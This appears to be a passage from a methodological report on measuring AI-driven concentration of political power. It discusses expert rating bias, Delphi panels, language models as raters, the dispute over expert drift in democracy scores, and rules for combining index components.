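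Raters' lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. The engineers who know how a ministry's automated units work may be sworn to secrecy, and may not know whether its generals would defy the president. A political scientist may understand the generals but not know how the automated units work. It would make sense for technical experts to estimate how many people an operation needs, and for experts on the country to judge whether those people would refuse. Where an inspector can publish a total without revealing secrets, every rater should receive it.

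Raters may also have conflicts of interest, because the people who know most about an AI company often work for it or depend on it for access. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some members of their panel may hold positions in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Vignettes might not expose this bias. An employee might judge invented companies strictly and be lenient only about their employer, but V-Dem's model assumes that each rater applies the same cut-points to every case.

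Suppose five people rate access to the leading AI systems. Three work for the dominant developer and answer 3, and two outsiders answer 1, so the average is 2.2. A model that estimates raters' reliability from their agreement might push the score closer to 3 by giving the majority more weight. It would be better to bar people from rating their own employer, record who has paid them in recent years, and publish the score with and without raters who have ties to the industry.

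Rater errors can also create a false link between AI and power. Marquardt (2019), in *How and How Much Does Expert Error Matter?*, warns that expert error may correlate with the outcomes that researchers study. If raters who follow AI news score every country that uses a lot of AI more harshly, an analyst would find that AI weakens checks on power even if AI had no effect. Raters who score the courts should therefore not be briefed on how much AI the government uses, unless that bears directly on the question.

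### A sample question with two vignettes

The following question is about the check on armed forces and police. Like the answers to V-Dem's questions, its answers describe conduct as well as using words such as "somewhat". For example, the middle answer to V-Dem's question on academic freedom means that academics routinely speak freely but strong criticism sometimes meets with repression.

> Suppose the country's leaders order the security forces to arrest the main opposition politicians across the capital, without any legal basis. Could people stop the operation by refusing to take part? "People" includes soldiers, police officers, machine operators and technicians. Assume everyone refuses except the leaders and up to 20 helpers they trust completely. Judge what would happen in practice, whatever the law says.

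| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No. The leaders and their helpers could complete the operation on time. |
| 1 | Hardly. Refusals would delay the operation, but the leaders could still complete it. |
| 2 | Partly. The leaders could carry out some of the arrests, but not most of them. |
| 3 | Yes. The leaders could carry out almost none of the arrests. |

Without the instruction to assume that everyone refuses, some raters would consider how many people the operation needs, and others how brave those people are. Both matter, but they need separate questions. The limit of 20 helpers is arbitrary, and a pilot should test whether a different number changes the ranking of countries.

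The first vignette is meant to lie near the border between 0 and 1:

> Armed drones and driverless vehicles patrol the capital and can detain people. Twelve operators, all chosen by the interior minister, can direct every machine from one room. About 400 technicians recharge and repair the machines. If the technicians refused to work, the operators would need half a day to switch to automatic charging.

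The second is meant to lie near the border between 2 and 3:

> The police use AI to find suspects, but human officers make every arrest. Arresting the main opposition politicians would take about 600 officers under four commanders. The president's eight bodyguards would obey any order. They could probably seize one or two politicians before the others went into hiding.

A strict rater might answer 0 and 2, and a lenient one 1 and 3. A rater who scores the second case below the first has probably misunderstood the question and should explain the answer. Two vignettes are too few to estimate three cut-points well, so a real survey would need several more, including some near the border between 1 and 2.

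An index builder could turn the result into a check score by converting the model's estimate back to the 0 to 3 scale, as V-Dem does with its own estimates, and dividing by 3. An estimate of 1.8 would become 0.6. The conversion can distort distances, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 may not be the same size as one from 0.3 to 0.2. V-Dem also publishes a range around each estimate that should contain the true value with a probability of 68%. As a rule of thumb, users can be reasonably confident of a change when the two estimates' ranges do not overlap. If a check score fell from 0.6 (range 0.5 to 0.7) to 0.5 (range 0.4 to 0.6), the ranges would overlap, and it would be too early to announce a decline.

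### Independent ratings or a Delphi panel

V-Dem's experts work alone, whereas experts in a Delphi study, like the one planned for the AI Power Disparity Index, can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The method is meant to produce agreement and to show where experts can't reach it.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study on 24 risks from AI between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons given for them. For questions about who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for it, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it.

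On average, the experts gave power centralization, one of the 24 risks, an 18% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and 11% if they took practical ones. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democratic norms. The experts agreed that users of AI were extremely vulnerable to this risk, but they disagreed much more about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues list power centralization among the risks with more disagreement, and think that the lack of historical precedents makes such estimates hard to calibrate.

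The wording may have added to the disagreement. The study's definition covers both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected one company to take control while everyone became richer would have had to choose which part to rate. Three rounds of feedback can't fix a question that combines two concepts, although the experts' written reasons can reveal the problem.

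Delphi is good at removing disagreements that come from a misread definition or a missing fact. If one participant knows that a country has automated its riot police, the others can learn this before the next round. But participants may also move towards the majority without learning anything, which makes their answers more similar but not necessarily more accurate.

Feedback also violates the rating model's assumption that raters' errors are independent. If five raters' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their average rating has a standard error of 0.45. If sharing their answers makes their errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error rises to √((1 + 4 × 0.5)/5), or 0.77. Their average would then be less precise than that of two independent raters. Sharing would also make their answers more alike, so an analyst who ignored the correlation would report more certainty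 even though the average had become less precise.

An index of power concentration could use a Delphi panel to settle its definitions and test its questions. For the annual scores, experts could rate alone, read each other's evidence without seeing the scores, and then rate alone again. If the ratings converged because someone had supplied a missing fact, the second-round ratings would be better, but if they converged without any new fact, the spread in the first round would be a better measure of the uncertainty. Publishing both rounds would let readers check how the ratings changed.

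### Language models as raters

Language models could rate every country at almost no cost, and unlike most human experts, they can apply the same standards to all of them. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) gave two models the wording of 53 V-Dem questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. V-Dem published its scores for that year after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

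OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower scores than the human experts in about 80% of countries, by 0.28 points on average, while Meta's Llama-3.1 gave higher scores in 97% of countries, by 0.5 points on average. Within a country, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with V-Dem's at 0.64 on average, and Llama's at 0.5. Both models came very close to the human scores where the experts agreed and differed most where the experts disagreed, so they were least reliable where an extra rater would have been most useful. According to the preprint of *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries.

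Averaging the two models' scores reduced the difference from the human scores to about 0.1 points, but only because one model scored lower than the humans and the other higher. Since nobody knows the direction of a new model's bias in advance, Weidmann and colleagues advise measuring it first. Vignettes might help here too, because a model that always scores too high resembles a human rater with low cut-points. They would probably not correct the whole error, since the models' biases were larger for countries that were harder to rate, and a clear invented case is easy to rate.

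Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise with newer models. One was JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV matched V-Dem's experts better than GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 had, and better than two current models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid about two cents per thousand answers. At that price, all 9,063 ratings cost roughly 18 cents, while Weidmann and colleagues estimate that human coders would cost tens of thousands of euros.

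Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because V-Dem's scores for 2023 have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. A fairer test would have the models rate a year whose scores V-Dem has not yet published. Because the models are cheap to run, researchers may also be tempted to run one model a thousand times and report a tiny margin of error. That would show high reliability, but it would not correct the model's bias if it tends to rate leniently.

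There are no established human scores for power concentration that we could use to measure a language model's leaning. Some of the most capable models also come from companies that the index would have to rate. A model can't know facts that a defence ministry or a developer has kept secret, but it may still answer confidently.

A more promising use of language models is to have them gather evidence and leave the judgement to people. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores, and propose that language models compile background information with references for each country, year and question. Experts would then verify and rank this information. For AI-driven power, a shared file could list purchases of automated weapons, court rulings and changes of ownership, so that raters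 would at least start from the same public facts. Raters should also be able to add evidence, because an important omission from the file could mislead all of them.

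## Choose between observable facts and expert judgement

V-Dem's model can correct for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same from year to year. If all the experts became stricter together, scores would fall even if nothing had changed in the countries they rate. Little and Meng started a dispute about this in 2024, when they compared expert scores with facts that take little judgement to record. The expert scores showed a decline in world democracy that mostly did not appear in the facts. An index of AI-driven power that relies on experts will face the same objection.

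### What Little and Meng counted

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. By this definition, the winner's share of the vote is objective, but whether the election was free and fair is not. They focus on elections because leaders who ban opponents or take over the media usually do so to stay in power. If more leaders were succeeding at this, fewer should be losing elections.

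| What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elections that the incumbent party lost | 1980–2020 | Rose until about 2000, then no clear trend |
| Winners' shares of presidential votes and legislative seats | From 1980 | Generally fell |
| Opposition parties legal and on the ballot (index from 0 to 1) | 1980–2020 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | From 1980 | Rose after the Cold War; since then term limits flat, the others slightly up |
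| Attempts by leaders to evade term limits | 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful; no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed for their work | 1992–2021 | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | 1992–2021 | Falling since about 2008 |

Only the jailing of journalists clearly got worse. Little and Meng also averaged 12 indicators into a single index, which was close to its highest level in 2020, whereas average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly over the previous decade. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but that trend depended heavily on India and China.

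Little and Meng proposed two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in observable facts, or experts may have become stricter as they read more about democratic decline. Little and Meng thought the second explained at least part of the gap, but they did not deny that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, had become less democratic.

### Replies from V-Dem and Freedom House

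V-Dem's researchers replied in the same journal issue. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede that their model probably could not correct for the experts all becoming stricter at once, so they looked for traces that such a change should have left in the data.

If expert raters had become gloomier about democracy in general, scores would have fallen fairly evenly across countries. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100, which counts against general gloom. Stricter rating, however, would not lower every score. If all raters raised their threshold for the top answer from 0.5 to 0.7, a country at 0.6 would lose that answer, while one at 2.5 would keep it. V-Dem recorded fewer declines among the most democratic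 countries than among those in the middle, which is consistent with both stricter rating and real decline.

Experts can also revise their old ratings when they submit new ones, so those who had become more pessimistic might have lowered their ratings for earlier years too. Less than 1.4% of experts changed their ratings for any of the variables examined in 2019 or later, and the changes did not lean towards pessimism. However, revising takes effort, and an expert who judged 2015 by the standards of 2015 and 2023 by those of 2023 could create a false decline without revising anything.

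Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether countries' scores had begun to rise and fall together, as they might if the same news affected all raters. Year-to-year changes have, if anything, become less similar across countries over the past century.

Their criticism of the factual indicators is at least as important as their defence of the experts. Little and Meng's index gives China a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when V-Dem's electoral index stood at 0.10. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and all four were easy to satisfy, such as having term limits in the constitution. Missing data also make the global trend look too stable, because countries without data for an indicator were more likely to be declining on V-Dem's index.

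Coding observable facts also requires judgement. In the dataset that Little and Meng used for election results, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% of the time on some questions. Even perfect agreement would not make a measure valid. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of counting a country as democratic if its name includes the word "democratic". Coders would all agree, but they would count North Korea as a democracy.

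Freedom House replied that its electoral scores had hardly changed either. Most of the decline it reports comes from civil liberties, which Little and Meng covered only through attacks on journalists. Freedom House pointed out that 31 journalists were killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, so by that measure the Russian press would appear to have become freer. By the time of the reply, independent Russian media survived only abroad. An observable measure can improve because repression has succeeded, since a government has less reason to attack journalists who have already left or fallen silent.

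### Tests with other data

If alarming news makes experts stricter, the experts most exposed to it should give the lowest scores. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) tested this with surveys of American political scientists by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors democracy in the United States. In October 2022, respondents who didn't use Twitter rated American democracy at 65 out of 100. Those who used it but didn't regularly post about democracy gave 68, and those who posted about democracy at least weekly gave 66.

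In a 2023 survey, 544 political scientists reported their links to V-Dem and rated a selection of 13 countries. Those V-Dem had invited to be raters gave higher average scores than the others for 12 of the 13 countries. Experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did.

These results make it unlikely that V-Dem recruits unusually gloomy people, but they are less informative about whether experts' standards have drifted. The surveys began in 2017, after the supposed change in standards had started, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys might not detect a profession-wide shift. If every expert had become 10 points stricter, comparisons between them would look the same.

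Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, came closest to holding standards fixed. They trained a statistical model to predict expert scores from 26 observable facts, such as changes of government and parties' shares of seats. The training data ended before 2000, when few people were writing about democratic decline. They then used the model to predict scores for later years from the same kinds of facts, and compared these predictions with the experts' actual scores. Both indices in the table run from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages for 167 countries.

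| Index | Expert score at its highest since 2001 | Expert score in 2022 | Predicted score at its highest since 2001 | Predicted score in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (electoral) | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

V-Dem's average fell by 0.037 from its peak, while the prediction fell by 0.011 and began to fall five years later. Freedom House's average fell by 0.060, while the prediction fell by 0.011. Part of Freedom House's gap may come from changes in its procedures. Around its 2006 edition, it reworded several questions and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23, and the large differences begin at about that time.

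Alarm that arose after 2000 doesn't affect the predictions, but they rest on the assumption that the observable facts are still related to democracy in the same way as before. In the twentieth century, a country with several parties in parliament usually also had a fairly free press. If leaders have since learned to keep the parties and silence the press, the model will overrate their countries. It rates Hungary, India and Turkey, among other countries, more favourably than V-Dem's experts do, and Weitzel and colleagues accept that either the expert judgements or the facts could be misleading.

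The scores do not track news coverage closely either. Little and Meng found that reports of events that damaged democracy peaked in 2019 and then dropped quickly, while V-Dem's average in Weitzel and colleagues' data kept falling, from 0.517 in 2019 to 0.494 in 2022. If coverage had driven the ratings, their decline might have slowed, although experts could have stayed pessimistic after coverage dropped.

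### Little and Meng's answer

Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, replied that none of their critics had disputed the stability of electoral competition or directly tested for a bias that grows over time. They also said critics had misused their index, which they built to track the world average, not to score individual countries. This answers the objection about China's score but not the one about missing data.

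Little and Meng's best argument is that if leaders had weakened people's rights, they should be staying in power longer, and they aren't. One possible explanation is that voters punish leaders who try. Another is that leaders have become less popular but also cheat more, which could leave the share of incumbents who lose unchanged. For example, a government that would have received 45% of the vote in a fair contest might hold on with 51% by cheating. Little and Meng mentioned this possibility in their first article but knew of no evidence for it.

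They also roughly calculated how much errors about individual countries could change the world average. If experts marked 10 of the world's 200 countries too low by a fifth of the scale, the average would fall by only 0.2 × 10/200, or 0.01. Producing the whole 0.037 decline among 167 countries would take about 31 such errors. Neither bias nor real decline confined to a few famous cases is therefore large enough to explain the trend.

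Both sides agree that the differences between the averages are small. Little and Meng object mainly to strong claims based on such small differences. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, from the same debate, supports this objection and argues that disappointed observers had earlier mistaken the end of democracy's expansion for a decline.

### What has happened since

V-Dem's *Methodology v16* refers users to an analysis by Tetteh and Edgell of how plausible it is that expert errors change over time. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of V-Dem's own experts to study pessimism. This avoids a weakness of the Bright Line Watch data, which included too few people who had rated their own country of expertise for V-Dem. But comparing pessimistic and optimistic raters at one point in time cannot show whether both groups have become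 stricter over the years.

Recent events give each side a new example. In the United States, the president's party lost the 2024 election, so an indicator of turnover would give the country the highest score for 2025. Yet V-Dem's liberal index fell by 0.18 that year. A gradual rise in experts' standards could hardly explain such a sudden drop, but sudden alarm among experts could. In Hungary, the government's defeat in 2026 fits Little and Meng's view that incumbents have not made themselves unbeatable. It also shows that turnover is a crude indicator, because the country's score would have jumped from worst to best overnight while the electoral rules stayed the same.

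Neither case settles a dispute about the world average. The American drop of 0.18 lowers the average of 179 countries by 0.001 if they are unweighted and by about 0.007 if they are weighted by population. Somer and McCoy (2026) observe in *Alarm or Caution?* that even people defending democracy often disagree about how urgent the danger is.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Suppose that facts register only open attacks on democracy, while experts also notice subtle ones. The changes over some period can then be written as

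ΔF = ΔB

ΔE = ΔB + ΔS + Δc

Here F is the score based on facts and E is the expert score. B is the part of democracy that open attacks damage, S is the part that subtle attacks damage, and c is how lenient the raters are as a group. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

ΔE − ΔF = ΔS + Δc

If the expert score falls by 0.04 and the score based on observable facts falls by 0.01, the 0.03 difference could come from subtle attacks, stricter raters, or any mixture of the two. More data of the same kind will not help, because it only shows the two effects combined. Researchers need evidence that would change under only one of these explanations.

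| Evidence | If methods became subtler | If raters became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings of old cases, from the same files | Same scores as before | Lower scores than before |
| Ratings of identical invented cases each year | No change | Steady fall |
| Count of specific subtle acts, with constant search effort | Rises | No change |
| Scores of countries that foreign media ignore | Fall wherever leaders use the methods | Fall less than those of countries in the news |
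| Later ability of voters and courts to overrule leaders | Declines | No change |

Constant search effort matters because better monitoring can make behaviour appear to get worse. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who argued that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses, so raters who relied on their reports effectively became harsher. Fariss built a model that allows standards to change over time, but it works only if researchers can name some variables whose standards have not changed, to serve as fixed points.

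### What makes a measure objective

The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that both sides use too narrow an idea of objectivity. People call raters objective when they are detached, procedures when they are reliable, and results when they are accurate. Little and Meng's concern begins with the raters, and V-Dem responds by pointing to its procedures. Even with detached raters and careful procedures, a score may not measure democracy accurately.

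Crasnow proposes judging a measure by how well it fits with theory, observation and successful use, all of which researchers keep correcting. Thermometers developed this way. People started from the feeling of heat, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and then trusted the instruments enough to correct the feeling. Researchers can check a measure of democracy against the finding that democracies do not go to war with each other. If a new index classified two warring countries as democracies, its makers would have to explain why.

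This is a sensible way to treat facts and experts, since each can be used to find errors in the other. But a measure can fit well with the theory, the raters and the case studies because they all come from the same alarmed profession. Crasnow says that the account neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy has declined. The account is also less useful for measuring AI-driven power, because a new index would have few established findings to fit.

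### The same problem with AI

The gap between observable facts and expert scores is harder to interpret for AI, because the methods people fear are new and AI gets a lot of alarming coverage. Suppose a government replaces most of the officials who review detentions with an AI system. Elections, term limits and the number of jailed journalists might not change for years. But experts might lower their scores at once, either because they noticed a real decline in democracy or because they had read many articles about AI and dictatorship.

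Weitzel and colleagues could train their model on scores from before the alarm about democracy, but nobody rated AI-driven power before people became alarmed about it. Experts can rate 2010 now, but they will apply today's standards and know what happened next. Such ratings are useful for comparing years on one standard, but they can't show how experts would have judged 2010 at the time.

Standards could also drift the other way, with raters becoming more lenient as automation spreads. Raters may be shocked by the first driverless patrol in a capital but find the hundredth ordinary. The score could then stay level while the check on armed forces disappeared. An index builder should therefore test for drift in both directions.

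Facts about AI can be easier to observe than many facts about democracy, because some of the subtle methods of concentrating power leave records, such as how long an officer spent on each AI recommendation or what share of planted errors the officer caught. Where inspectors can't get such records, the index has to rely on expert judgement, and its makers should take precautions before the first edition.

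### Safeguards to build in from the start

Each year, raters could score a few old cases again without knowing that they are old. The index team would keep the evidence files from earlier years, mix them with new ones, and remove names and dates from all of them. Some raters will recognise a famous country, so the files should mostly cover lesser-known ones. New raters should score the old files too, because returning raters may remember their previous answers.

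Having raters score the same vignettes every year shows how large the drift is. Suppose the panel's average check score for the invented armies falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in three years, while a real country's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. If raters became stricter about both by the same amount, 0.10 of the country's 0.15 drop is drift and only 0.05 is real. But raters may become harsher about a government in the news without becoming harsher about an invented one. The re-rated files help to check this because they describe real events.

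A language model could serve as another fixed point. An index team can store an open-weight model and give it the same instructions every year, whereas a company may update or withdraw a commercial one. The stored model's standards, including any bias, would then stay constant. It should rate only the disguised files, so that it is less likely to repeat published scores from its training data. The team should use its ratings to test for drift, not to replace the panel.

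The index should publish the facts and the expert ratings as separate series and report the gap between them. Averaging them would hide the disagreement that readers most need to see. The fact-based series should cover the same countries and indicators every year, or at least show how the result changes when countries drop out. Otherwise a government could improve the world average by ceasing to publish its data. Separate series also make selective quotation easier to spot. Crasnow reports that autocratic rulers have cited Little and Meng's work as proof that others exaggerated the decline of democracy, and an AI company could cite a flat trend in the fact-based series in the same way.

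Finally, experts who lower a score should predict how an observable fact will change if they are right, and by when. Suppose they cut a country's score for courts from 0.7 to 0.5 in 2027 because new software sends political cases to judges friendly to the government. They might predict that, in a random sample of similar cases, the share of challenged government decisions that judges reverse will fall from 30% to below 20% by the end of 2029. If it stayed at 30%, their explanation would look weaker. One failed prediction proves little, but if most failed over several years, readers would have good reason to distrust the raters.

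The chosen fact should be hard to fake and should not depend on the raters' own opinions. It may also need replacing once officials learn to manipulate it. Knutsen and colleagues describe a test for election fraud that looks for suspicious patterns in the digits of reported results. Once researchers had discussed the test publicly, dishonest officials could learn to randomise the digits. Similarly, a ministry that knew which court cases an index followed could accept defeat in those and ignore the rest. The team should therefore announce the type of case in advance but draw the sample afterwards.

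## Combine the components: averages or necessary conditions

Once an index team has scored the five checks, it has to decide whether to combine the scores into one number, and by what rule. Different rules can rank two countries in opposite orders even when everyone agrees on every score. The choice depends first on whether the scores are effects of one underlying trait or parts that together make up the concept.

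### Symptoms and parts

Reflective components are effects of a latent variable, which can't be observed directly. In an intelligence test, for example, psychologists assume that a person's ability affects all the answers. Constitutive components make up the concept itself. *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the United Nations' measure of human development, which by definition consists of life expectancy, education and economic development, and so is not a separate cause of them.

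The difference affects how to treat an unusual score. If a pupil answers nine reflective questions well and fails an equally hard tenth, the failure is probably a slip, and averaging reduces its influence. If a country has high incomes and excellent schools but people die young, the low score reflects a real shortfall, and someone has to decide how far the other achievements make up for it.

Scholars disagree about which kind of components democracy has. In *Political Democracy*, the sociologist Kenneth Bollen treated political rights and civil liberties as reflective, so if a country's democracy declined, he expected them to decline as a result. *Democracy as a Latent Variable* (Treier and Jackman 2008) applied a reflective statistical model to Polity's indicators and found enough measurement error to affect studies that use democracy scores to explain other things. The reflective view makes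 it possible to estimate this error, because disagreement among symptoms of the same trait is a sign of error.

The political scientist Gary Goertz argues, by contrast, that competitive elections are part of what democracy is, not something that democracy causes. His book *Social Science Concepts and Measurement* follows a tradition going back to Aristotle, in which a good definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Goertz adds that the logic for combining conditions can change between the levels of a concept.

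The five checks are also constitutive parts of dispersed power, since no single trait makes a country's chips widely available and its soldiers human. Within a check, however, some indicators may be reflective. Ratings of judges' independence and of the government's compliance with rulings probably both depend on how strong the courts are, so it makes sense to average them. Teorell and colleagues similarly combine eight ratings of clean elections, including ballot fraud and intimidation, using factor analysis, which estimates one underlying trait from how the ratings rise and fall together.

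A high correlation between components does not prove that they are reflective. The tyres of a car wear out at similar rates, but a driver still needs all four. Even if the components are constitutive, researchers need a theory to establish whether each one is necessary or whether one can replace another.

### Five rules and what they assume

The table applies five common rules to two checks that score 0.4 and 0.9.

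| Rule | Calculation | Result | What can make up for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.65 | An equal gain in another score |
| Geometric mean | √(0.4 × 0.9) | 0.60 | A proportional gain in another score, unless the low score is 0 |
| Product | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | The same as for the geometric mean |
| Minimum | Lower of 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.40 | Nothing |
| Maximum | Higher of 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.90 | Any single high score |

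For n scores, the mean is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

With the mean, a gain of 0.2 in one component offsets a loss of 0.2 in another, however low either score already is. With a geometric mean, if one score halves, another must double to offset it, which becomes harder as the low score approaches 0. The product ranks countries in the same order as the geometric mean if all have the same number of scores, but its values are lower. The minimum is suitable when every component is necessary, and the maximum when any one component is sufficient.

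If every score is either 0 or 1, the product, the geometric mean and the minimum are identical, because each equals 1 only when all the scores do. They differ only for partial scores, which are usual in politics. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* (Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the arithmetic mean for its simplicity, although New Zealand drops from 10th to 19th of the 27 countries under a geometric mean.

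### V-Dem's compromise

V-Dem's electoral democracy index gives equal weight to the product and the weighted average of five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), and freedom of expression together with alternative sources of information (X).

The product treats all five as necessary:

M = E × S × C × A × X

Teorell and colleagues explain that wide suffrage means little if officials invent the results, and clean elections mean little if only a tiny part of the population may vote. They considered using the minimum, the strictest reading of a necessary condition, but the lowest component alone would then determine the score. In a product, every component affects the score and acts as a weight on the others.

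A product alone would miss some real differences, however. Authoritarian governments sometimes lift censorship and allow opposition parties before they hold a first free election. As long as nobody has elected the country's leaders, E is 0, and the product stays at 0 however much freer the country becomes. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, add a comparison between Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections, and Italy under Mussolini. Both restricted the suffrage, but Swiss people without a vote could still join associations, protest and read independent media. These freedoms partly made up for the missing votes, so the index also needs an average:

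D = E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4

Elected officials and suffrage get half the weight of the others because they are easy to fake. Communist states, for example, had universal suffrage and elected leaders but no free press or rival parties. V-Dem's team had no strong reason to prefer the product or the average, so it gives them equal weight:

index = M/2 + D/2

The 2026 methodology uses the same formula and weights as the 2016 paper. V-Dem (2026) also lists the average and the product as separate indices, so users who reject the compromise can use either one instead.

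Suppose a country scores 1 for elected officials, 1 for suffrage, 0.9 for clean elections, 0.9 for freedom of association and only 0.2 for freedom of expression.

M = 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

D = 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.75

index = 0.081 + 0.375 = 0.456

If freedom of expression had also been 0.9, the index would have been 0.827. Censorship therefore lowers this country's index by 0.371 points, 0.284 through the product and 0.088 through the average. The same loss of free expression lowers the index much less where other components are already weak. If clean elections and freedom of association were both 0.3, the index would fall only from 0.353 to 0.234.

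The product also partly offsets the low weight that the average gives to suffrage. If a perfect democracy took the vote away from half its adults, the average would fall only to 0.94, but the product would fall to 0.5 and the index to 0.72.

The average and the product can differ widely. Teorell and colleagues found that the average can be as high as 0.77 when the product is 0. The zero must then be for elected officials or suffrage, because a zero for clean elections, association or expression would limit the average to 0.75. Liechtenstein before 2003 may have been such a case, since Coppedge and colleagues say people there were free to speak and organise but did not elect the executive. The index is the mean of the average and the product, so in this example it would be 0.385. Readers who think democracy requires elected leaders will find this too high, and those who care more about everyday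 freedom will find it too low.

For most countries, the choice of formula has less effect. V-Dem's index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with versions that use a pure product, a pure average or several other mixtures of the two, because countries that do well on one component usually do well on most. But the correlation between components depends on which components and years are compared. In election years, freedom of association and freedom of expression correlated at 0.92, while elected officials and clean elections correlated at only 0.16. If AI weakens some checks well before others, the formulas will give different results more often.

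V-Dem's liberal democracy index adds constraints on the executive and individual liberties to the electoral index. Let P be the electoral index and R the score for constraints and liberties:

liberal index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × R + 0.5 × P^1.585 × R

The team chose an exponent of 1.585 so that a country with P = 0.5 and R = 1 would score 0.5. Raising 0.5 to that power gives one third, which is the value the formula needs to produce that score.

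This formula gives more weight to courts and legislatures where elections are good. If R falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a country with P = 0.8 loses 0.24 points, while one with P = 0.3 loses 0.13. That is reasonable for liberal democracy, which requires both elections and restraints, but it would be questionable for power concentration. Where elections no longer restrain a ruler, the courts may be the last institution that does, so losing them should arguably lower the score by more.

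### Two countries that change places

State A has five weak checks, each scoring 0.6. State B scores 1 on four checks and 0.05 on the fifth. The table includes a version of V-Dem's compromise that weights all five checks equally in the average.

| Rule | State A | State B | Less concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.81 | B |
| Half product, half mean | 0.34 | 0.43 | B |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
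| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.05 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.05 | A |

B's four perfect scores give it a mean of at least 0.8, even if its fifth check disappears completely. V-Dem's compromise also ranks B ahead of A. The geometric mean puts A ahead, but only narrowly. If B's weak check scored 0.08 instead of 0.05, its geometric mean would be 0.603 and B would lead again. Expert ratings are rarely precise enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.08.

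Which rule is right depends on which check has failed in State B and what the other checks can do without it, so better data would not settle the question. If B's government gets its money from oil but the country has independent courts, a free press and human soldiers who can refuse orders, B may well be safer than A. But if one office in B controls all news and every AI assistant, citizens may never learn that they need to use the other four checks.

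### When every check is needed and when one is enough

Let dispersal be a score from 0 to 1 for how widely a country's power is spread, and let concentration be 1 minus dispersal. Some checks work like the links of a chain. A court can restrain a government only if someone discovers the abuse, a judge rules against it and officials carry out the ruling. When every link is necessary, dispersal is the lowest score:

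dispersal = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

concentration = 1 − min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = max(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂, …, 1 − xₙ)

A check that scores x has failed to the extent 1 − x, and concentration equals the largest of these failures. If the three checks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the failures are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, so concentration is 0.8.

Other checks are alternatives, any one of which can stop a takeover. In March 1920, rebel units occupied Berlin and the German army's leaders refused to fight them. A general strike and the refusal of civil servants to cooperate ended the coup within days. The army had failed as a check, but the government's dependence on people's work was enough. For alternatives, dispersal is the highest score:

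dispersal = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

concentration = 1 − max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = min(1 − x₁, 1 − x₂, …, 1 − xₙ)

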